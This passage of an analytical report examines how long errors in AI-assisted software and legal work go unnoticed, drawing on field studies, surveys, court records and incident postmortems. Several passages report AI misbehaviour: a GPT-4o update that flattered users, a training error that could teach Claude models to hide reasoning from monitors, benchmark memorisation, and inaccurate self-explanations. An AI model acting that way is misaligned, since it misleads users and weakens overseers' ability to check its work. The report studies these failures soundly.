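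The company can check whether labels are missing at random by using session logs or interviews to investigate a random sample of its unlabelled errors. If labels are missing at random, about 17% of these errors will come from AI. If the riskier work is labelled least often, as in the example with a ratio of 0.35, about 29% will.

### Comparing code of the same age and kind

AI-written code is recent, so its known errors must have short latencies, an effect called right truncation. The earliest use of Claude Code that Khosravani and Mockus found was in March 2025. By the end of that October, none of its errors could be more than eight months old, while some human errors were decades old.

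In the earlier example with a 1% daily chance of discovery, known errors had lasted an average of 42 days before discovery in work that was 100 days old, and 93 days in work that was 400 days old. If the newer work came from AI and the older work from people, reviewers would seem to find AI errors more than twice as fast as human errors. Even if both had the same number of errors per line, the AI's error rate would look 64% as high as the human rate, because fewer of the AI's errors would have been found.

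As before, the remedy is to compare entry cohorts over equal periods, which here means comparing AI and human code from the same month. This may be hard at a company that switched to AI quickly, because people wrote little of its recent code.

Comparisons of AI and human errors also have to use the same kind of code. Wang and colleagues found AI code concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic. Suppose that errors in tests take 10 days to find and errors in core logic take 60, whoever made them. If 80% of the AI's errors are in tests and 20% are in core logic, and people's errors are split the other way, the AI's errors take 20 days to find on average and people's take 50. The difference comes entirely from the kind of code, even though reviewers seem to find AI errors much faster.

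The fairest test would assign similar tasks to AI or to people at random, and have the same reviewers check both.

### Errors with several causes

In the shipping example, suppose a manager asked the agent for "free shipping over 50" but meant 50 or more. The agent followed the instruction literally, and a colleague approved the code after a quick glance. SZZ would attribute the error to the AI, although the vague instruction and hurried approval both contributed.

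In *Learning from Past Mistakes*, Garousi (2026) traced 374 defects at a large software company to 389 human errors, so about 4% of the defects had a second cause. In one case, a faulty database procedure and a duplicated input together produced a wrong payroll calculation. The study covers only human errors, and none of its 18 categories is for careless review. Mixed causes are probably more common in AI-assisted work, where one person may give the instruction and another approve the result.

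Even categorising the defects involves judgement. A manager who reclassified 55 of them without seeing the original labels matched those labels on the origin of 80%. Garousi also found it much harder to identify who had made an error than who had fixed it, because a fault could build up over changes by several people.

The counting rule can change how many errors a company attributes to AI as much as the facts can. Suppose that AI drafted the code behind 100 escaped errors, and that 40 of these also involved a vague instruction from a person. The company would attribute 100 errors to AI if it counts by who wrote the code, 60 if it counts by the earliest cause, and 80 if it splits the mixed cases equally. It can use any of these rules to track a trend if it applies the same one throughout.

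Approval should be recorded separately from the cause of an error, because every escaped error has by definition passed a check. If a hurried approval were listed as a cause, errors could be attributed to it instead of to the AI or the instruction. It is more useful to record how each change was reviewed, whoever wrote it, and then compare escape rates between kinds of review.

People also have reasons to favor one explanation of an error over another. A company that sells an AI tool would rather blame the customer's instructions or review. Managers who cut review time, or a developer who made the mistake, may prefer to blame the tool. A developer who wants credit for the AI's work has a reason not to label it as AI-generated.

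*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* treats the person directing the AI as the author, however much of the code the AI wrote. This makes it clear who has to answer for an error, but a company that recorded only the responsible person could not compare AI work with human work. It also needs a separate record of whether AI or a human did the work.

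Garousi's company tried to reduce fear of blame by replacing engineers' names with codes, giving feedback privately, and promising not to use the data for pay or discipline. Senior managers could still link the codes to names, so the engineers had to trust that promise. For 253 of the 374 defects, the engineer who repaired the defect also classified its origin. That engineer knows the code best but may also have written the faulty code, so someone with no stake in the answer should recheck a random sample.

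## Field data and surveys on errors in AI-assisted work

Researchers have used labels and classifiers to track AI-written code through thousands of public projects. Their studies record who wrote faulty code, who repaired it, or whether it is still there, but rarely when anyone noticed the fault. Surveys of software teams cover errors that reached customers, and court rulings document invented citations in legal filings.

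### Who introduced and repaired security flaws

Wang and colleagues applied their classifier to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published CVEs to estimate whether a person or an AI had written each vulnerability and each repair. The classifier attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. Those it attributed to AI were about as severe as the rest (a median of 7.0 out of 10, against 7.1), but attackers could exploit 87% of them over a network, compared with 81% of the human ones.

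The paper reports contradictory results on repairs and doesn't reconcile them. AI's share of the vulnerabilities is larger than its share of the repairs in every programming language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. But when the vulnerabilities are split by date, AI's share of the repairs is larger, by 3 to 5 points throughout 2022.

Neither result is reliable, because the classifier makes too many mistakes. It was right about 72% of the time in testing, and its scores imply that it labelled about 29% of human-written files as AI. A collection with no AI code could therefore appear to be 29% AI, which is more than the AI share Wang and colleagues found among the vulnerabilities. They also put AI's contribution to code at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Their abstract describes AI code as concentrated in tests and routine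 connecting code, but they measured a higher AI share in core logic (34%) than in tests (22%).

The study measures who introduced defects but not when they were found. Its abstract says that AI-introduced defects persist longer when review is shallow, but its results include no figures for how long any defect lasted.

### How many AI-introduced issues survive

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified AI commits by the coding assistants' own labels instead of using a classifier. They collected 302,600 of these commits, made by five assistants, from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. For each commit, they ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after the change and attributed any new warning on a changed line to the AI. They then looked for the same warning in the latest version of the repository.

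About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. About 89% of these were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Another 6% were correctness issues and 5% were security issues. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

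Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The share hardly depended on age:

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If issues disappeared at a constant rate and about 21% remained after two months, fewer than 1% would remain after nine. The flat pattern suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest stay. But the researchers searched every branch of each repository, including branches that developers may never have merged, so an issue on an abandoned branch would count as gone even though nobody fixed it.

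The 22.7% is also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that 14% were false alarms. Their accuracy figures for survival imply that 48 of the 99 were still present, about twice the share in the full data. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the hand-checked issues were probably not typical of the rest.

Liu and colleagues measured how long issues survive in AI-written code. An issue can survive because nobody has noticed it or because people have noticed it and don't mind. It can also disappear undiscovered when someone deletes or rewrites the file for another reason. A few of their cases show how long repair can take. A maintainer fixed an unused variable the next day, while an undefined variable that could crash a popular web-scraping tool lasted 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which an agent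 added in December 2024, was still there when the study ended. The researchers didn't compare these results with human code because they thought too many developers use AI without labeling it.

### Whether AI code gets changed sooner than human code

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to compare code by AI agents with code by people. They followed 648,959 lines from 1,467 pull requests by agents and 1,327 by people, all merged into the same 215 repositories. They recorded when someone first changed or deleted each line, up to the end of 2025.

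By then, people or agents had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so on any given day an untouched agent line was about 17% less likely to change than an untouched human line in the same repository. The two rates did not differ in the first two weeks, and the gap was widest after 90 days.

These figures give every pull request the same weight. Weighting every line equally instead gives a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues use an invented example to show why weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% when counted by line and 1% when counted by pull request.

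This study counts any modification as an event, including new features and tidier layout as well as repairs. Code may also stay unchanged because nobody has found its errors yet. To look for signs of this, Rahman and colleagues sorted the later changes by purpose. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, and the researchers conclude that there is no sign of agents' defects surfacing later. This evidence is weak because they identified bug fixes by keywords in the commit messages, without checking the results by hand. They also typically followed unmodified lines for only about seven months, and security flaws in large projects often last for years.

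They also summarise several competing studies. Xia and Miller found that agent code changed at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrective work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests were followed within 30 days by another that fixed them, compared with 2.34% of human ones.

The second study comes closest to what an organisation would need, because it counts repairs of errors that passed review and follows every pull request for the same length of time. But the gap has two possible explanations. More errors may be escaping review in the agents' work, about 57% more than in human work, with people finding them at the usual speed. Or errors may escape at the same rate in both, say in 10% of pull requests, and people may be catching the agents' errors faster, finding and fixing 37% of them within 30 days compared with 23% of the human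 ones.

### Errors fixed before the commit

All these studies begin with a commit or a merge, so they miss any error that the AI made and corrected earlier. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, looked for such errors in session transcripts that record every test run and its result. The transcripts came from a project where Claude had written all of the code and tests, a 21,000-line tool for analysing Apple software built over several weeks under one person's direction.

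He searched them for a failed test followed by an edit and then a pass. This pattern doesn't always indicate an error, because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. An AI model therefore read and classified each case, and a person checked every case classified as an error.

Claude generated code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it introduced an error that the tests caught before any commit, so the commit history doesn't show these errors. Eight were in the tests themselves and four were in the working code. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the code correctly but had not updated a test to match. The true number must be higher, since Leith could count only errors that the tests caught. He also lost some transcripts because the software deletes them after 30 days by default.

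These hidden corrections affect the denominator of the escape rate, which is the number of errors found so far. Suppose an AI agent commits work containing 100 errors in a year, and reviewers catch 80 of them. The next year it makes another 100 errors, but tests its work and removes 60 before committing.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent made | 100 | 100 |
| Removed before the commit | 0 | 60 |
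| Caught by reviewers | 80 | 24 |
| Found after release | 20 | 16 |
| Escape rate, counted from the commit | 20% | 40% |
| Escape rate, counting all errors | 20% | 16% |

The escape rate doubles when counted from the commit, although fewer errors reach users. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in the code they review, but they may be as good as ever, because the agent's tests have probably removed the easiest errors. The last row shows how well the whole process works. Judging the reviewers requires counting from the commit and comparing errors of similar difficulty.

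Including errors caught before commit also lowers the average latency. If the 40 committed errors last 30 days on average and the other 60 last a few minutes, the average over all 100 is about 12 days. People also correct their own mistakes before committing, but hardly anyone records these corrections, so a company that used session logs for AI work but only commits for human work would make the AI's escape rate and latency look too low by comparison.

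Leith also checked what Claude told the user. About 94% of its simple factual statements were accurate, but around one in ten of its explanations of a problem's cause was at least partly wrong. Between a fifth and a quarter of its responses had at least one inaccuracy. A wrong diagnosis can make an error last longer without leaving any trace in the code.

### What software teams report

In 2026, several companies paid for surveys that asked software teams about errors in production, the live systems that customers use. All these companies sell products that help find or prevent such errors.

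- *Undo (debugging tools).* The research firm Coleman Parkes ran this survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). It questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. As Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.
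- *Qodo (code review).* Censuswide surveyed 500 engineers and engineering leaders at large US companies in March. According to Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), one in four organisations had suffered a complete outage caused by AI code.
- *New Relic (monitoring).* In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), most technology leaders rated AI code above human code at review, but 78% reported more incidents after release. IT Brief UK adds that 82% had had at least one production failure linked to AI code in six months.
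- *Sauce Labs (testing).* Wakefield Research surveyed 400 US executives and engineering leaders, and 80% had traced an incident or a defect that affected customers to AI code in the past year. Albee (2026), in *AI is Writing Your Code Faster Than Anyone Can Check It*, presents the results for Sauce Labs.
- *CloudBees (software delivery).* Of more than 200 technology leaders at large companies, 81% reported production failures tied to AI code, according to Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (2026).
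- *Aikido (security).* Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026) covers 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the US. When asked about vulnerabilities in AI code, 20% reported a serious incident and 49% a minor issue.

The agreement around 80% is less impressive than it looks, because the question is nearly bound to get that answer from a large company. Suppose each AI-written change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident. The chance that a company has at least one incident in *n* changes is

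1 − 0.999^*n*

If each AI-written change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, 39% of companies making 500 changes in six months would have at least one incident, as would 80% of those making 1,600. If AI became twice as reliable and companies made 3,200 changes, the figure would still be 80%. The surveys are therefore a poor measure of how often AI code fails. Most large companies would probably also report at least one incident from human-written code.

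The answers also depend on memory. People remember a dramatic outage better than a quiet one, and may place an old incident inside the six-month window. Someone also had to decide whether AI was to blame, which is difficult even with good records, and many of the respondents were managers who may not have investigated the incidents themselves. The surveys selected respondents by role and type of company, and Undo's respondents worked on the complex systems where debugging is hardest.

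The answers about checking are more useful, though they are also estimates. In the New Relic survey, 62% said their teams often ship AI code without checking it line by line. Undo's respondents estimated that 35% of AI code reaches production before the team fully understands it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. These figures are consistent with people checking AI work less than it needs, but without comparable figures from before AI, we can't tell from them whether checking has declined. Undo recommends tracking defect rates and mean time to resolution, but time to resolution measures only how fast a team fixes errors it already knows about.

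A company's logs would be better evidence than its managers' memories. Suppose a company had 20 incidents from 1,000 changes in the year before it adopted AI, and 36 from 2,400 changes in the year after. Its managers would truthfully report 80% more incidents, but the rate per change would have fallen from 2% to 1.5%. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers did release more software with AI, but also worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code went live. Liu and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 807 repositories that adopted the AI editor Cursor, which found a temporary rise in the pace of work and a lasting rise in code complexity. The study didn't measure incidents, but errors may be harder to find in more complex code.

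### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who use AI sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist in their filings, just as some scientific papers cite fabricated references. These errors are easier to study than software bugs because a filing has a date, a named author, and an opponent with a strong reason to check it.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, there were 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor.

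The database therefore grew by about five cases a day in 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. Some of the growth may come from older decisions that Charlotin added later. Lawyers may also be using AI more, opponents may be checking more citations, and judges may be more willing to write about the problem, but the count doesn't show how much each of these four factors contributed.

Outsiders exposed nearly all the errors in the database, but that follows from how it is compiled. It omits lawyers who catch a fake citation before filing, and may also omit those who notice one later and quietly withdraw the document. The share caught by outsiders therefore can't be used to estimate how many fakes lawyers catch themselves.

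Knowing whether the opponent or the judge noticed first is more informative. In the best-known early case, opposing counsel and the court both challenged at least six invented court decisions. According to Charlotin, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Opposing lawyers sometimes miss fabricated citations too. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges, while preparing for the hearing, found that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the errors.

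An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, covers 114 US cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors. Of the law firms involved, 90% were solo practices or small firms. The plaintiff's side produced 56% of the fakes and the defence 31%. Small firms may use AI less carefully or have fewer people to check a filing, but they may also handle more of the cases in which such errors come to light.

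The analysis treats opponents and courts as one group. Anyone who reads the rulings could separate them to measure how well opponents check. If judges were the first to notice in 30 of 100 cases, opponents would have missed at least 30% of the fakes, and probably more, because some fakes get past both.

### Tracking latency over time

None of these sources tracks the detection latency of AI-produced work over time. The closest is Liu and colleagues' table of surviving issues by age, but it compares code of different ages on a single date. Even if they followed each month's new issues for the same length of time, they would be measuring how long issues stay in the code rather than how long people take to discover them.

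For software, the date of the first bug report indicates discovery better than the date of the repair. Researchers could combine it with the labels on AI commits and report, for each quarter's code, how many errors people found within one month and within six. For court filings, they could use the date when an opponent or judge first questioned a citation. Charlotin's database is organised around rulings, which come later, so a latency based on the ruling date would include the time the court took to decide.

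## Case reports of automated errors found late

There is no record of how latency changes over time in AI-produced work, so the best dates come from reports on single incidents. Companies sometimes publish these reports after a fault in an automated system causes trouble, and explain when the fault began and why their checks missed it. Most of the cases below involve faults in AI systems, or in the tests that measure them, rather than in work that an AI did for someone.

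### Wrong digits that looked right

The case with the longest delay predates today's AI systems. On 24 July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine. The copy listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room as 14. Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the machine saved space by cutting each page into small pieces, grouping pieces that looked alike, and storing only one from each group. If it grouped a 6 with an 8, the copy could show a sharp 8 in place of the 6.

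The wrong digits in the scans looked clear, so nothing prompted readers to check the original until the numbers made no sense. In a cost table scanned several weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out because such tables normally run in ascending order.

The bug was about eight years old, and customers were using hundreds of thousands of machines from the affected product lines. A simple test might have exposed it much sooner. Kriesel reproduced the error by printing a page of numbers, scanning it, and comparing the scan with the original.

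Xerox had already warned in its manuals that the "normal" setting, which made the smallest files, could substitute characters, but the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of this. On 7 August, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin told customers that the factory settings were safe. The next day, a reader of the company's blog reported the fault on two models even at the highest quality, and Xerox replied that it was confident this was a different problem. On 11 August, Dastin acknowledged in *Update on Scanning Issue* that a software bug also affected the factory and highest-quality settings.

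The patches that Xerox began releasing on 22 August prevented new errors but couldn't identify old ones, because the scans don't show which digits the machine replaced. If the paper original is gone, those errors may never be found. Invented citations in court filings are easier to catch because anyone can check whether the cited case exists.

### Complaints that looked like normal variation

Users often notice when an AI system gets worse, but a new fault can be hard to see in their complaints because some users complain every day. In 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first bug began on 5 August and the problems peaked on 31 August. The Decoder reported that by late August, developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube.

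The problem at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs overlapped and produced a confusing mix of symptoms. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared.

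An invented example shows why finding an error can take weeks. Suppose users send about 1,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 100, and a bug adds 50, too few to notice in a single day. If the days vary independently, averaging over *n* days reduces the standard deviation to 100/√*n*, so the extra 50 reaches two standard deviations only after 16 days. But if all 50 come from one type of hardware that handles a tenth of the traffic, where daily complaints have a standard deviation of 10, the increase is noticeable on the first day.

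Something similar happened to Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
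- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, so the complaints caused by the 26 March bug added to existing ones. The company's own tests and everyday use didn't reproduce the problems at first.

The bug of 26 March went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is too few to establish a catch rate, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms either model raised.

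### Metrics that looked healthy

The instruction to keep answers short had gone through several weeks of testing with no drop in scores. During the investigation, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

OpenAI had a more visible failure of this kind a year earlier. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to these results. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began a full rollback the next day.

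The trial with users was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal. If people tend to reward flattery, the same bias could both cause the fault and make the trial look successful. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for sycophancy.

In another case, the metric itself was faulty. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, and AI companies widely used it to compare models. A model passes a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

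OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected working code. The original reviewers may have missed such faults because checking that a test fits the known solution is easier than imagining every other correct solution.

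The figures imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points. In at least one of these, the model's reasoning contained details recalled from the real software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, so this material had probably been in their training data, and a rising score could reflect memory instead of skill.

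The audit started from problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, such as those Shen and colleagues encountered with patches for Django. The share of faulty problems may therefore be higher than 82 in 500.

### A training error that affected three models

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed an error that could have weakened one of its checks. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the program that scores answers during training also has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but reveals less. Anthropic generally tries to prevent this access, but a technical error exposed the reasoning to the scoring program in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, in which the model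 practises tasks and receives scores. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the models' reasoning.

The report doesn't date the error or its discovery, but the error must predate Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic also had a warning, because it had already found a separate error that exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in its critique, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

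Redwood Research argues that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the scoring program received would probably have caught the later error. The arithmetic supports this, at least if the samples are representative. The chance that 100 samples include at least one exposed case is

1 − 0.92^100 = 99.98%

The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample. The inspector would also have had to know that the scoring program should not see the reasoning. Redwood Research describes its account of what went wrong inside the company as speculation.

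Anthropic used known examples of cheating to test its monitoring of training, and the monitor reliably flagged about 90% of them. The examples covered misbehaviour by the model but not mistakes in what the scoring program could read.

### Faults that need rare conditions

Some faults do no harm until several conditions coincide, so users can't notice them before then. On 12 November 2026, customers around the world began reporting problems with Microsoft 365 (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). Microsoft traced the outage to a July update for the servers that direct traffic to its services.

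Constantin (2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary report in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Under heavy load, an update could make tasks on a server block one another until the machine ran out of processing power and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

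In November, the servers suddenly received extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. An unrelated fault had removed nearly 14% of their capacity the day before. If traffic spread evenly, this loss alone gave each remaining server 16% more work (1/0.86). When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive.

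The latency of such a fault depends largely on how rare the conditions that trigger it are. Suppose a fault appears only on days with both a traffic surge and a loss of capacity, and each happens independently on one day in 50. Both happen on one day in 2,500, so the average wait is almost seven years. If surges become five times as common, the wait falls to 500 days, even though checking has not improved.

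Late discovery also made the repair harder. Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly undo a change from several months earlier, so its engineers had to write a new update.

Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). This statement doesn't settle whether a programmer used AI to write the July update. The scanners and the CrowdStrike crash show that faults in ordinary software can also go undetected for months or years, so a long detection latency in an AI system isn't necessarily due to the AI.

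### Comparing the dates

The table gives the earliest date for each error that the reports support. For Claude Code, it covers only the bug of 26 March.

| Case | Error entered | First missed sign | Discovered | Who noticed | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox scanners | About 2005 | Wrong digit in a cost table, weeks earlier | 24 July 2013 | A user | About 8 years |
| Claude service bugs | 5 August 2025 (first of three) | Complaints in August | By 12 September 2025 | Users, then Anthropic | At most 38 days |
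| Claude Code bug | 26 March 2026 | Complaints that Claude was forgetful | By 10 April 2026 | Users, then Anthropic | At most 15 days |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | 27 April 2025 | OpenAI, partly through user feedback | 3 days |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Slower gains in scores from about August 2025 | By 23 February 2026 | OpenAI | At most 18 months |
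| Exposed reasoning | Before February 2026 release of Opus 4.6 | An earlier, similar error | By April 2026 | Apparently Anthropic | Unknown |
| Microsoft 365 | July 2026 | None reported | 12 November 2026 | Customers, then Microsoft | 104 to 134 days |

Even these dates depend on what counts as discovery. For the two Claude service cases, the table uses the date by which Anthropic had found the cause. If the first accurate complaint counts as discovery instead, the latency could be only a few days.

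The cases also called for different remedies. OpenAI needed to act on a useful warning it already had from its testers. Microsoft needed to test on the machines it actually used. Anthropic could have separated complaints by product version and hardware, but to catch its training error it needed to inspect directly what the scoring program received. Most of Xerox's wrong digits looked plausible, so readers could have found them only by comparing them with the original.

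Seven cases can't show how common any of these problems is. They include only errors that someone found and made public, and dramatic failures are more likely to attract attention than small ones. Users or customers noticed the problem first in four of the seven, but errors that insiders caught quietly are mostly missing, as they are from the database of court rulings.

Right truncation also helps explain the short latencies of the AI cases. Fortune (2026) dates the launch of Claude Code to early 2025, so an error in it that goes unnoticed for as long as the Xerox bug did won't be found before 2033.
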